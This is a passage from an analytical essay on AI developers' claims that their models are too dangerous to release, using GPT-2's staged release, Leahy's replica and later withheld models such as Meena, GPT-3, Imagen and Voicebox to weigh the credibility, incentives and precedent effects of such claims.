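Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger of GPT-2 as clickbait. Howard reported that much of the academic reaction was similar, holding that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to make it sound special. Lowe noted that news outlets give more space to a dangerous AI system than to an improved one, that OpenAI had invited coverage by giving journalists access, and that, as a non-profit, it could expect publicity to bring in donations. According to Shevlane, OpenAI was raising capital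 in 2019 and moving away from being a non-profit, which made onlookers more suspicious. Lipton thought the company had done something similar before, when it got coverage in the New York Times for the finding that a program trained towards the wrong goal learns behaviour its makers don't want, which he considered unsurprising.

Shevlane also describes how a developer can gain from a danger claim without being cynical. Withholding a model achieves nothing if others already have an equally good one, so a developer that withholds its model has to present it as new, as researchers do when they want credit for a breakthrough. It is therefore hard to call one's own model dangerous without also praising one's own work, and other researchers, who compete for the credit, notice the praise. One of them tweeted "So it's dangerous now" after noting that GPT-2's error on a standard test of word prediction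 was 0.8 lower than the previous record.

Claims of danger can also be used to suppress research. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which followed two workshops that May, warned that "alternative release strategies" could become "something of a loophole". If research uncovered a risk in a model, people with a financial stake in the model could suppress the finding in the name of responsible release, and nobody could hold them liable for censorship. The charge against OpenAI is almost the reverse, that it exaggerated a danger rather than played down a real fault. The institute also feared that publishers might overstate the harm in work by marginalised researchers as a pretext for rejecting it. It recommended panels of outside experts and a public list of rejected papers, with reasons.

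How large must the gain be before a dishonest developer makes a false claim? If it cares only about money, lying pays when

gain from the claim > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

Suppose the publicity is worth $2 million and exposure would cost the company $20 million in lost trust. Lying is then profitable if the chance of exposure is below 10%. If outsiders cannot check the claim, that chance is close to zero, and even a small gain would make lying profitable. This is why premise 2 gives the most reason to doubt the claim when combined with premise 1.

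The gain has to be net of the cost of withholding the model. If the same company could have earned $5 million by selling its harmless model, it loses $3 million overall by calling the model too dangerous to sell, even if nobody finds out the claim was false. OpenAI had no product on sale in February 2019 and would otherwise have given GPT-2 away, so it had no sales to lose. A company with paying customers gives up more, unless it can get both the publicity and part of the revenue by selling the withheld model to approved buyers, as became possible with the restricted models of 2026.

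Premise 2 gives a reason for suspicion, but it cannot show that any particular claim is false, since a developer may profit from a true warning. Lipton allowed that OpenAI's staff could have been honestly worried by the fake articles their model wrote, and that the company could also have courted the press. A senior member of OpenAI described similarly mixed motives to Shevlane. He said that the company had wanted to withhold the model because of possible misuse and also as a symbol, to "take a stance" against the usual practice. A Google blog post had mentioned generating long articles as an exciting application, and he and his colleagues wanted to frame the debate before others did. He also recalled expecting a very bad reception. He was speaking after the event and had a reputation to protect. But the reception was bad, with Anandkumar calling the decision "Malicious BS" on the first day,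 and a developer deciding whether to copy OpenAI would have had to count that as a drawback.

To measure the gain, someone would have to compare developers that made danger claims with similar developers that announced equally good models without such claims. A burst of press coverage after a claim is weak evidence of a gain by itself, because better models also attract more coverage.

### Would others copy it?

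AI researchers immediately parodied the claim. Vincent describes a meme in which they announced an amazing breakthrough in the laboratory but said the results were too dangerous to share at the moment. Anyone could make such an announcement without being refuted.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, mocked how little OpenAI required before calling something dangerous. In a tweet that The Next Web reprinted, he wrote that every new human being could also spread fake news and conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should stop making babies. If possible misuse is enough, a developer can call nearly anything dangerous without lying. Lowe disliked the joking because he thought students who saw famous researchers mock the decision would learn to dismiss the social effects of their own work.

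OpenAI agreed that others might follow it and hoped they would. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* describes the decision as an attempt to establish a norm under which researchers would continue potentially dangerous work but keep some of the results inside the laboratory. Supporters replied that restraint needs a precedent too. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who would follow than about whether anyone would. OpenAI was thinking of careful laboratories with dangerous models, while its critics were thinking of any laboratory that wanted publicity or an excuse to withhold its work.

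Axios adds that no major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons. A smaller group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI, had gone further in November 2018 by adopting a policy of publishing nothing without an explicit decision to do so. Adopting such a blanket policy involves no claim about any particular result, so it brings no credit for a breakthrough, and a company seeking publicity would have little reason to imitate it.

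Premise 3 is a prediction about cause and effect, and one objection to it is that developers don't need danger as an excuse. A company can just keep a model to itself, as AI researchers with commercial reasons often did. A danger claim helps most when withholding a model without explanation would look bad. In 2019 the field expected laboratories to share trained models, so a respectable reason for not sharing was useful. Where companies routinely keep their weights private, nobody asks them why, and the claim is useful mainly to a company that has to explain why the public cannot use its model at all.

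Another objection is that a precedent can be narrow. Which later developers can use it depends on why people accepted the first claim. If they accepted OpenAI's claim because of its reputation, any laboratory with a good reputation can repeat it. If they accepted it because OpenAI had released a smaller model, printed unselected samples and promised to discuss the matter again in six months, a developer that does none of these things cannot appeal to the case. Critics who wanted to stop others from copying the claim could have insisted on these conditions instead of rejecting it.

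Evidence for premise 3 would be a rise after 2019 in danger claims from developers that cited GPT-2 or gave reasons like OpenAI's. The count would have to leave out models that their owners would have kept private anyway. It would also have to separate claims backed by evidence from claims that weren't, because OpenAI was hoping for a rise in well-supported claims.

### What false claims do to true ones

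Anandkumar said that the attention given to GPT-2 was unhealthy for researchers and the public. The Next Web paraphrased her as less worried about fake news written by AI than about fake news about AI. The site argued that dozens of headlines about a system that was clearly not too dangerous had hurt research, damaged the press's credibility and distorted politicians' beliefs. Shevlane found that many researchers regarded the public's picture of AI as a shared resource that OpenAI had polluted. One of them compared overstating AI's progress to running up a credit-card debt in public trust that the whole industry would have to repay. Another, writing in 2020 about announcements of human-level AI rather than GPT-2, said that people who keep "crying wolf" stop being taken seriously.

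False claims of danger make true ones less believable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and their developers announce the danger 90% of the time, which gives 90 true claims. If developers of the 900 harmless models falsely announce danger 5% of the time, they add 45 false claims. A reader should then give any one claim a 67% chance of being true (90 of 135). If developers of harmless models announce danger 50% of the time, they make 450 false claims, and the chance falls to 17% (90 of 540).

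The last column of the table adds an outside check, assuming that the checkers confirm 90% of true claims and mistakenly confirm 20% of false ones.

| Harmless models whose developers claim danger | True claims | False claims | Chance that a claim is true | Chance that a confirmed claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 90% |
| 20% | 90 | 180 | 33% | 69% |
| 50% | 90 | 450 | 17% | 47% |
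| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% | 33% |

In the bottom row, developers announce danger equally often whether or not their models are dangerous. The claim is then worthless as evidence, because the probability that the model is dangerous is 10%, the same as for a model picked at random. But a mediocre check restores much of the value that claims lose when some are false. At a false-claim rate of 50%, it raises the probability of danger from 17% to 47%. It would probably also lower the false-claim rate, because developers have less to gain from lying when they are more likely to be caught.

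Honest developers may also stop giving warnings if readers no longer believe them. Suppose half of the 90 developers who would have given a true warning stay silent, while the 450 false claims continue. Only 45 of 495 claims are then true, or 9%, and a model whose developer calls it dangerous is slightly less likely to be dangerous than one picked at random.

The example treats all developers alike, but real readers don't have to. In the fable, the villagers stop believing one boy. If people remember which companies have raised false alarms, they can discount those companies and go on believing the others. But a company gets a bad record only when somebody exposes its false alarms, which brings back the problem of checking, and a new company has no record at all. Headlines make it harder to tell companies apart, since a reader who remembers only that "they" once said an AI was too dangerous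 will hold it against every developer.

The damage to science also depends less on whether the claim of danger is false than premise 4 suggests. A researcher who cannot reproduce a result because the model is secret has the same problem whether the model is dangerous or harmless. If the claim is false, withholding the model is worse only because it makes no one safer.

An experiment could test the part about trust. Researchers would show people a danger claim that turned out to be false, then a new claim from either the same developer or a different one, and measure how much less people believed the new claim. If belief fell only for the developer that had been wrong, premise 4 would be much weaker.

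### Accepting a claim provisionally

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true. The premises describe what people lose by accepting false claims, which has to be weighed against what they lose by ignoring true ones. Suppose that delaying a model deprives society of one unit of benefit but would prevent all the harm if the model is dangerous. If the claim of danger has a 67% chance of being true, the delay is worthwhile when the harm would exceed 1.5 units. At 17%, the harm would have to exceed six. Even a badly abused claim can therefore justify a short delay when the possible harm is severe. A long delay forgoes more benefit, so it requires either a greater possible harm or better evidence.

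Accepting OpenAI's claim about GPT-2 could mean believing it or treating the decision to withhold the model as legitimate. Nobody could force the company to publish in 2019, so researchers and journalists could decide only these two questions, and they could accept the withholding without believing the claim. Howard did roughly this. He would not say whether OpenAI should release the model, but he thought it was good that people had a couple of months to prepare before others reproduced it. Zhang wanted the model published but accepted that a small delay might be wise for particularly dangerous technologies of this kind, and asked OpenAI to commit to a date if it thought GPT-2 was one. EFF complained, among other things, that the company had given "no date or plan for final release".

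People who accept a claim on these terms give the developer time to support it without yet believing it. The developer names a date and the evidence it will produce by then, and lets some outsiders test the model in the meantime. If the date passes without the evidence, people stop treating the withholding as justified. The precedent argument does not count against this arrangement, because its conclusion concerns claims backed only by the developer's word. A developer that must produce evidence in three months also has more reason to fear exposure than one that can stay silent indefinitely.

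The arrangement has two weaknesses. When the date comes, the developer may ask for more time or say that the evidence is itself too dangerous to publish, which leaves outsiders without evidence, as before. The arrangement also does little against hype, because a developer gets its headlines on the first day. The Next Web doubted that the public would read the later, sober articles about GPT-2 as eagerly as the alarming ones. If so, a company that wants only attention can promise evidence in three months and lose very little when that evidence turns out to be weak.

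## The reply that restraint needs a precedent too

Publishing a model after its developer has warned about it also sets a precedent. Later developers learn that a warning works only until somebody ignores it, and other researchers learn that ignoring one is normal. Supporters of OpenAI's decision worried more about this precedent than about the one in premise 3. They also thought AI researchers needed practice at holding work back, because researchers who have always published everything are unlikely to show restraint the first time they build something harmful.

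Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued in his reply to Hugh Zhang in The Gradient that GPT-2 was a "good toy example" on which researchers could work out expectations and guidelines while the stakes were low. He held this view although he doubted that GPT-2 would seriously disrupt the internet and expected somebody to put an equivalent online within a few months whatever OpenAI did. He most feared that people would use language models to fake public support. People had spotted the fake comments against American net-neutrality rules because nearly all of them followed the same format, but a language model could write each one differently.

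Howard shared the concern about norms, though he stayed undecided about GPT-2 itself. He was not sure he wanted "to promote a norm that zero-day threats are OK in AI", using the computer security term for threats that defenders have had no time to prepare for. He had been warning about the misuse of language models for a while, and had found that people did not take the problem seriously until they saw it happening. On this view, OpenAI's announcement alerted people to the threat, and withholding the weights gave them time to prepare. But Howard also thought that the only practical defence against automated disinformation was to use the same tools to detect and answer it, and that this would work better if many people had them.

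In August 2019, Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate. But she thought it might be useful as a precedent, since people would now see it as an option for later projects. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of its own model, Grover, liked OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". A laboratory can stage a release without the fanfare and without claiming that its model is dangerous.

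### Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2

Connor Leahy, the Munich student who built a copy of GPT-2, at first meant to publish it. He announced the copy in two posts on 6 June 2019, then reversed his decision in two more on 13 June and kept it private.

*Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) describes how an undergraduate with no funding trained a model of that size. Google lent him its specialised processors for free, without a formal application. He had never used them or trained a model of this type before. He spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on the project, and the final training run took about a week. He promised to publish the weights on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

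Leahy gave his reasons in the other post, which ran to about 11,000 words. He thought that people already had many ways to deceive each other online and that language models were only the latest. Making such models public might push society to deal with the underlying weakness. He also argued that automatic detectors would not remove the need for trust, because people would have to trust the detector instead of their own judgement. He asked readers to argue him out of his plan.

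Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked with Leahy for about an hour. Leahy learned that the company had debated the decision more than its announcement suggested, and Clark told him about possible dangers of the model and how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy was grateful but still not convinced.

Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then persuaded Leahy not to publish. Shlegeris argued that whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous, somebody would eventually build a dangerous model, and researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. Leahy stood by most of what he had written a week earlier, but he now argued that researchers should be able to delay a release for more testing without ridicule, even if their worry turned out to be mistaken. Otherwise, he argued, the pressure to publish first would lead them to cut precautions.

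By then he also knew that his copy was much weaker than GPT-2. Leahy (2019), in *Addendum*, compared the two on standard tests of word prediction. The scores are *perplexities*, which measure how much probability a model gives to the words that actually come next. If a model gives the N correct words in a test the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

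A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a perfect one would score 1.

| Test | Kind of text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia articles | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | Passages from novels | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | Newspaper articles | 36.51 | 202.29 |

The LAMBADA gap is the most telling because the test is to predict the last word of a passage, which a reader can guess only by following the sentences before it. GPT-2's score corresponds to giving the right word a probability of about 12%, and Leahy's to about 0.9%. Zelikman's estimate for people, a score of roughly 1 to 2, corresponds to 50% or more. The best program before GPT-2 scored 99, which corresponds to about 1%, so Leahy's copy did worse than the previous record.

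Leahy did not know this when he announced the model. He had used about as much hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper closely, so he assumed the result would be about as good. His first evaluation let training text mix with test text and used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. The samples he published came from a version only about halfway through training. With OpenAI's help, he found that the copy was weak, probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. His claim to have a powerful model was honest but false, and he corrected it within a week because he let others help him test it.

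In a comment under his post, Leahy called his decision mostly symbolic. When he learned that the copy had failed, he was at first more eager to publish, since most of the safety concerns no longer applied. He kept it private to signal good faith, so that cooperation would already be the default when somebody succeeded. But he did think publishing might have some effect, because another team could start from his weights and use less computing power. He also believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but he chose not to try.

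### Did flattery change his mind?

Some readers attributed Leahy's reversal to status. He had written that he tended to assume the worst and had expected OpenAI either to ignore him or to turn on him, but well-known researchers took him seriously. One reader suspected that he would have published the model out of spite if anonymous strangers had made the same arguments rudely. The reader also pointed out that an essay on why he was withholding the model gave him a place in history that a failed copy could not.

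The timing counts somewhat against this. OpenAI was the most prestigious party involved, and an hour of its attention did not change his decision. He also answered many public comments, some of them mostly snide. But respect may have made him more willing to listen even if the argument persuaded him, and we can't separate the two effects from his account.

His motives do not affect whether the argument for restraint is sound, but they do affect how widely others will follow his example. If restraint depends on senior staff telephoning each person who copies a model, it will not work for a hundred students, even if it works for one. Shlegeris has said that he would not have contacted Leahy if Leahy had not announced his plan publicly, and most people who intend to publish a model give no such notice.

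### One team is enough

Leahy's restraint kept a model of GPT-2's size off the internet only until August, when the two Brown students published their better copy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is likely even if everyone means well. Suppose several teams could each publish a harmful model, and each will do so only if it thinks the benefits outweigh the harm. Some teams will overestimate the benefits, and because one release is enough to make the model public, the outcome depends on the most optimistic team's judgment.

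If each of N teams has a probability p of wrongly judging release safe, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one team publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten teams are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. For twenty teams it is 88%. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or careless.

The paper's historical examples include the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite.

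Bostrom and colleagues suggest that teams share their information and reasoning before acting, as Leahy did by inviting replies. If a team cannot reach the others and is about to publish something they have all held back, it has probably overestimated the benefits, so it should publish only if its estimate of the net benefit exceeds some margin. In one worked example, that margin is about half the size of a typical error when there are two teams, and a whole typical error when there are four. Leahy's decision closely fits another option, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought": a team keeps its own opinion but lets the group decide what it does.

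Agreement from even one other team helps a lot. The table is for the same ten teams, assuming each also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless model dangerous.

| Teams that must agree before anyone publishes | Chance that a harmful model gets out | Chance that a harmless model stays private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% | Almost zero |
| 2 | 26% | Almost zero |
| 3 | 7% | Almost zero |
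| 6 | Below 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 65% |

In the bottom row, any team can block publication, so the most worried team decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. A norm against publishing once any developer has voiced a concern would have the same effect, and the results would be even worse if some developers only pretended to be worried. OpenAI's critics feared the outcome in the bottom row, while its supporters feared the one in the top row.

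Voting helps less in practice than these figures imply, because real teams read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes. If all ten teams always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong decision would be 10% under every rule. Wrongly withholding a model is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing it, because a team can publish the model later but nobody can recall published weights. That is a reason to lean towards caution, but a weaker one if the model is withheld indefinitely.

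A more general objection is that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported him. The choice of voters also matters for AI models. A team that thinks copying a model is a bad idea may never build a copy, so a vote among the teams that have copies would lean towards publishing.

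GPT-2 shows how easily one team can end everyone else's restraint, but it is poor evidence that this does harm. The curse is a problem only when publishing is a mistake, and OpenAI published the full model itself in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

### Forgiving people who were wrong

Leahy wanted researchers not to penalise anyone for a safety concern that turned out to be mistaken. This norm would encourage honest developers to speak up but would also protect dishonest ones. In the invented example used for premise 2, lying was profitable only if the chance of exposure was below 10%. If researchers forgave nine out of ten exposed false claims as honest mistakes, the average cost of exposure would fall from $20 million to $2 million, the same as the gain from lying. Lying would then be profitable unless exposure was certain.

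Forgiving honest mistakes is safe when somebody can inspect the evidence. Fire brigades, for example, want to deter hoaxers without punishing callers who mistake steam for smoke, and they can usually tell the two apart by going to look. Leahy's mistake was easy to forgive because he had published his code and samples and reported the embarrassing scores himself. A developer that refuses all outside tests gives others no way to tell whether it was mistaken or lying.

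His norm is also safer to apply to quiet delays than to public warnings. A laboratory that spends two more months testing a model and says nothing gets no headlines, so it has little reason to invent a danger. Researchers could accept such delays without proof, but ask for evidence when a developer announces that its model is too dangerous to release.

### Caution or disbelief

A fire drill teaches people what to do because they know it is a drill. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, but most people learned of it from headlines about a dangerous machine. People who saw no harm follow and never learned that it was an experiment may take the next warning less seriously.

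Hugh Zhang's letter in The Gradient suggests another way that practice could teach the wrong lesson. He expected people to grow sceptical of deceptive technologies, but he accepted tight restrictions on destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, because knowing about a virus does not protect anyone from it. If he is right, withholding a text generator is poor practice for withholding a model that helps people make weapons. Zelikman disagreed about text. He argued that people can learn to distrust photographs, but that they use written and spoken language to tell each other almost everything.

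The people closest to the case drew mixed lessons from it. Peter Eckersley, research director at the Partnership on AI, called the staged release "a useful experiment" that had revealed many details the field needed to get right. In July 2020, Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao to replicate OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, in the open. He told VentureBeat, in *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI’s GPT-3*, that convincing machine-made content would keep getting cheaper whether or not his group released a model.

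EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* estimates that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. It compares the alarm over language models to "security theatre", since a large company loses little by putting a model behind a paid service and calling that a contribution to safety. But it also says the group would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times the size of GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do. Leahy had withheld a weak model in 2019 for the sake of the norm. Within about a year he was working to publish much stronger ones, and the remaining caution applied only to models far larger than any yet built.

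Clark, who had wanted OpenAI to create historical examples for the field, had also changed his emphasis by 2024. *GPT2 Five Years On* quotes him as wary of policies that depend on very confident forecasts of risk, including licensing AI developers and impeding large open models. He remained confident in the GPT-2 announcement's less noticed recommendation that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. He also favoured having third parties measure the systems.

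None of these people speaks for the public, which had read little beyond the headlines. A better test of public disbelief came in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

### What researchers said they wanted

A survey from the same year found more support for restraint among AI researchers than the mockery on Twitter suggested. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. They replied between 16 September and 13 October 2019, when OpenAI had published half-size GPT-2 but not the full model.

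A majority of respondents (59%) agreed that research institutions should practise *pre-publication review*, meaning a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethical implications of publishing. Of all respondents, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. While 84% said that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, only 22% said so of the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, training data and models.

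The low response rate leaves room for error, and people who already gave AI safety high priority were more likely to support review. Agreeing to a discussion before publication is also a much weaker commitment than agreeing to withhold anything, and the question did not cover whether outsiders should believe a developer's warning. Still, the result suggests that OpenAI's critics were defending a stricter rule about sharing models than most respondents held. It also points to a way of practising without false alarms, which is to review all work before publication. A laboratory that does this gets used to asking about harm without having to call any particular model dangerous.

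Some of this became routine. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began requiring authors to describe the wider impact of their work, and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers reviewed them. Zhang and colleagues mention both steps alongside GPT-2 as changes in publication norms, but do not show that GPT-2 caused either.

### Respecting the pause and checking the claim

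American microbiologists managed a pause of this kind in 1974. They agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The people who could have broken the pause had agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues report that it held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines.

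Hugh Zhang's request for a fixed release date was simpler, since it needed only OpenAI's agreement. Zelikman considered a delay of some months but rejected it because he didn't believe that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications in any particular length of time. Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he also argued that a promise to wait for better laws would sound like a threat, and that refusing outright would have more effect on the public. But a developer that wanted publicity for a harmless model would also choose an open-ended refusal.

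A fixed date for publishing the weights is also flawed, because the developer should not publish if tests have shown that the model is dangerous. A deadline for evidence, as in provisional acceptance, avoids this problem and gives other teams a reason to hold back their copies until then. Three or four teams might wait three months for test results. If the wait is indefinite, the number of teams will grow as training gets cheaper, and twenty teams are unlikely to keep waiting.

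The choice of testers matters too. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies scored above 2, and the Partnership on AI scored 1.89. OpenAI was among the more trusted companies, but researchers would probably believe a warning more readily if a scientific body had confirmed it.

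Leahy's first announcement already had several of these features. He named a date 25 days ahead, said he would publish by default, and invited anyone who objected to give reasons before then. The people who wanted restraint therefore had to make their case, as Shlegeris did.

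## Who copied the claim between 2019 and 2025

According to premise 3 of the precedent argument, if people accept one respected developer's unchecked danger claim, other developers will make the same claim. Between 2019 and 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all withheld models and gave possible harm as a reason. It is harder to establish whether they were copying the GPT-2 decision, because few mentioned it and some had other reasons to keep their models private.

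### Grover and CTRL

Two teams that built text generators soon after GPT-2 concluded that publishing was the better defence. One team designed Grover to write fake news so that it could study how to detect it. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it. The team then turned Grover into a detector and tested it on a mix of human and machine articles, where guessing would score 50%. The largest version classified 92% of articles correctly when the largest Grover had written the fakes. Among detectors about a quarter of that size, the one made from Grover scored 80% and the best of the others scored 70%. The team concluded that if developers kept generators private, "there will be little recourse against adversarial attacks".

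Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, gave further reasons for the release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. Training the largest model cost only $35,000, so a serious forger could build a bigger one. He also thought that existing generators were too easy to detect and too hard to control to do significant damage. The team published its code and smaller models in June 2019, and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied for it. Zellers said that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this, although he argued that Grover was not very dangerous. He was unhappy with the vetting, which took time and followed rules that his team had made up "in a completely unilateral way". He suggested that reviewers might vote on such releases instead. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the team published the largest model's weights several months later.

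Salesforce published all versions of CTRL in September 2019. The largest had 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2, and *CTRL* (2019) called it the largest language model yet released to the public. Users could steer the model by giving it a made-up web address. One CNN-style address was dated September 2007 and described a meeting between the American president and the British prime minister. The model wrote a plausible report of George W. Bush meeting Tony Blair, although Blair had left office that June.

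The paper called openness and replicability "central aspects of the scientific ethos", and argued from history that scientists' self-imposed moratoriums had failed to control technologies with many uses. Salesforce's researchers consulted the Partnership on AI and held an exercise to imagine malicious uses. They released the model with a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and an email address where users could report what they were doing with the model. Spammers were unlikely to report themselves, but the researchers also planned to look for uses on their own. They published some of the questions they had discussed before the release, and outsiders could download and test the models.

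### Google's chatbot Meena

In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, but did not let the public try it. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, attributed this to the challenges of "safety and bias" and said Google might share the weights in the coming months. MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* said the caution was probably a good thing. It mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and misogynistic remarks within hours of its release on Twitter in 2016.

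Unlike OpenAI, which had worried about how people would use GPT-2, Google worried about what Meena might say to them. It offered no evidence for this concern. Its researchers had measured whether Meena's replies made sense and were specific to the conversation, and reported a combined score of 79%, against 86% for people. They said they had not yet studied other qualities. Because Google withheld the model, outsiders could not check the score or look for the safety problem. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues noted in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) that this made Google's experiments hard to reproduce. Several of them worked at Facebook, which had a competing chatbot.

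Facebook had published that chatbot, BlenderBot, three months after Google's announcement. Facebook AI's *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020) offered the complete model and code, and the largest version had 9.4 billion parameters. Synced (2020) reported that in Facebook's own tests, people found it more engaging than Meena in 75% of comparisons. In August 2022 the company, by then renamed Meta, released a chatbot with 175 billion parameters. Meta required people who tried the demonstration to be over 18, to accept that the chatbot might make untrue or offensive statements, and to promise not to provoke such statements (Meta AI, 2022).

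Meta's conditions show that Google had identified a real problem, but the two companies disagreed about whether it justified withholding a chatbot. Google also withheld Meena's successor, LaMDA, from general release. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google opened a chatbot based on LaMDA to the public. The technology still produced false and offensive replies, but Google now had a competitor with a very popular product.

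### GPT-3 as a paid service

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and let approved customers use the model over the internet from June 2020. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for research, safety and policy work. Few organisations could have run such a large model themselves. OpenAI could also respond to misuse more easily, so a hosted service "feels inherently safer" than publishing the model, after which nobody could restrict access to it.

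OpenAI compared the decision with GPT-2. It said misuse of an open model was "difficult to prevent", but with a hosted model it could review each customer's application before it went live and cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or deception. It considered an application riskier if users could generate large amounts of any text they liked. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology.

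OpenAI had better evidence of danger for GPT-3 than it had in February 2019 for GPT-2. In its GPT-3 paper, it reported that readers could tell the model's short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Some outsiders, including the Middlebury Institute and the University of Washington, could also test the model, but OpenAI at first accepted very few of the tens of thousands of applicants to its academic programme. Developers without the weights had to wait almost two years for an equivalent, until Meta gave researchers OPT-175B, which had as many parameters as GPT-3, in May 2022.

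GPT-3 is weak evidence for premise 3. OpenAI needed revenue, so it would probably have kept the weights even if nobody had feared misuse. The service also let OpenAI restrict a model while earning money from it, so it gave up little by citing danger.

### Imagen, Parti and Stable Diffusion

Google made its clearest danger claims about two programs that draw pictures from written descriptions. It announced one of them, Imagen, in May 2022 but withheld the code and a public demonstration. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) warned that people could use such programs for "harassment and misinformation spread", and said that the training data made Imagen "not suitable for public use at this time".

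Outsiders could check part of the second reason. Google had trained Imagen on about 460 million captioned images of its own and about 400 million from LAION, a public collection. Independent researchers had already audited LAION and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and anybody could repeat their work. For Imagen's own behaviour, readers had to rely on the paper's "small scale internal assessments", which suggested that the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

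The paper also listed Imagen's poor drawings of people among its reasons for withholding the model. Raters judged its pictures more photorealistic than the originals 39% of the time overall, and 44% when the researchers left out images with people. Poor drawings of people are a good reason not to sell the model, but they slightly weaken the case for fearing harassment, since they make the model less useful for faking photographs of people.

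Google announced Parti a month later and withheld the model, code and data until it had further safeguards. The team used animals as the main characters in many of its examples because it was worried about pictures of people. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) reports that bears, wombats and raccoons worked better than geckos or fish, probably because their paws resemble hands. Google published the 1,600 descriptions it had used for testing, so other developers could try their own models on them.

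Stability AI, a start-up, announced a controlled release of Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August and published the full model on 22 August. By Solaiman's account, somebody leaked the weights at about the same time. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as comparable to Imagen and Parti. After Google announced Imagen, its restraint kept models of this kind from the public for about three months.

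The harm Google had named did follow. Kapoor and colleagues had judged the added risk from open models to be considerable in the case of fake sexual images of real people. Google's claim was not false, but it was of little use because another company did not share its view. Google later added safeguards and sold access to newer versions of Imagen, and by February 2024 the public could use one through a website.

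### Three models that copy voices

On 16 June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a program that could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. Meta declined to publish it "because of the potential risks of misuse", in a statement that eeNews Europe printed. The Independent noted that Meta had not pointed to specific harms, although others had warned of scam calls and faked news events. TechRadar's *Meta says its new speech-generating AI tool is too dangerous to release* attributed the old phrase to a company that had not used it, as newspapers had done with OpenAI. Meta shared audio samples and a research paper, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), so outsiders could hear that the program worked but could not test how easily a fraudster could use it.

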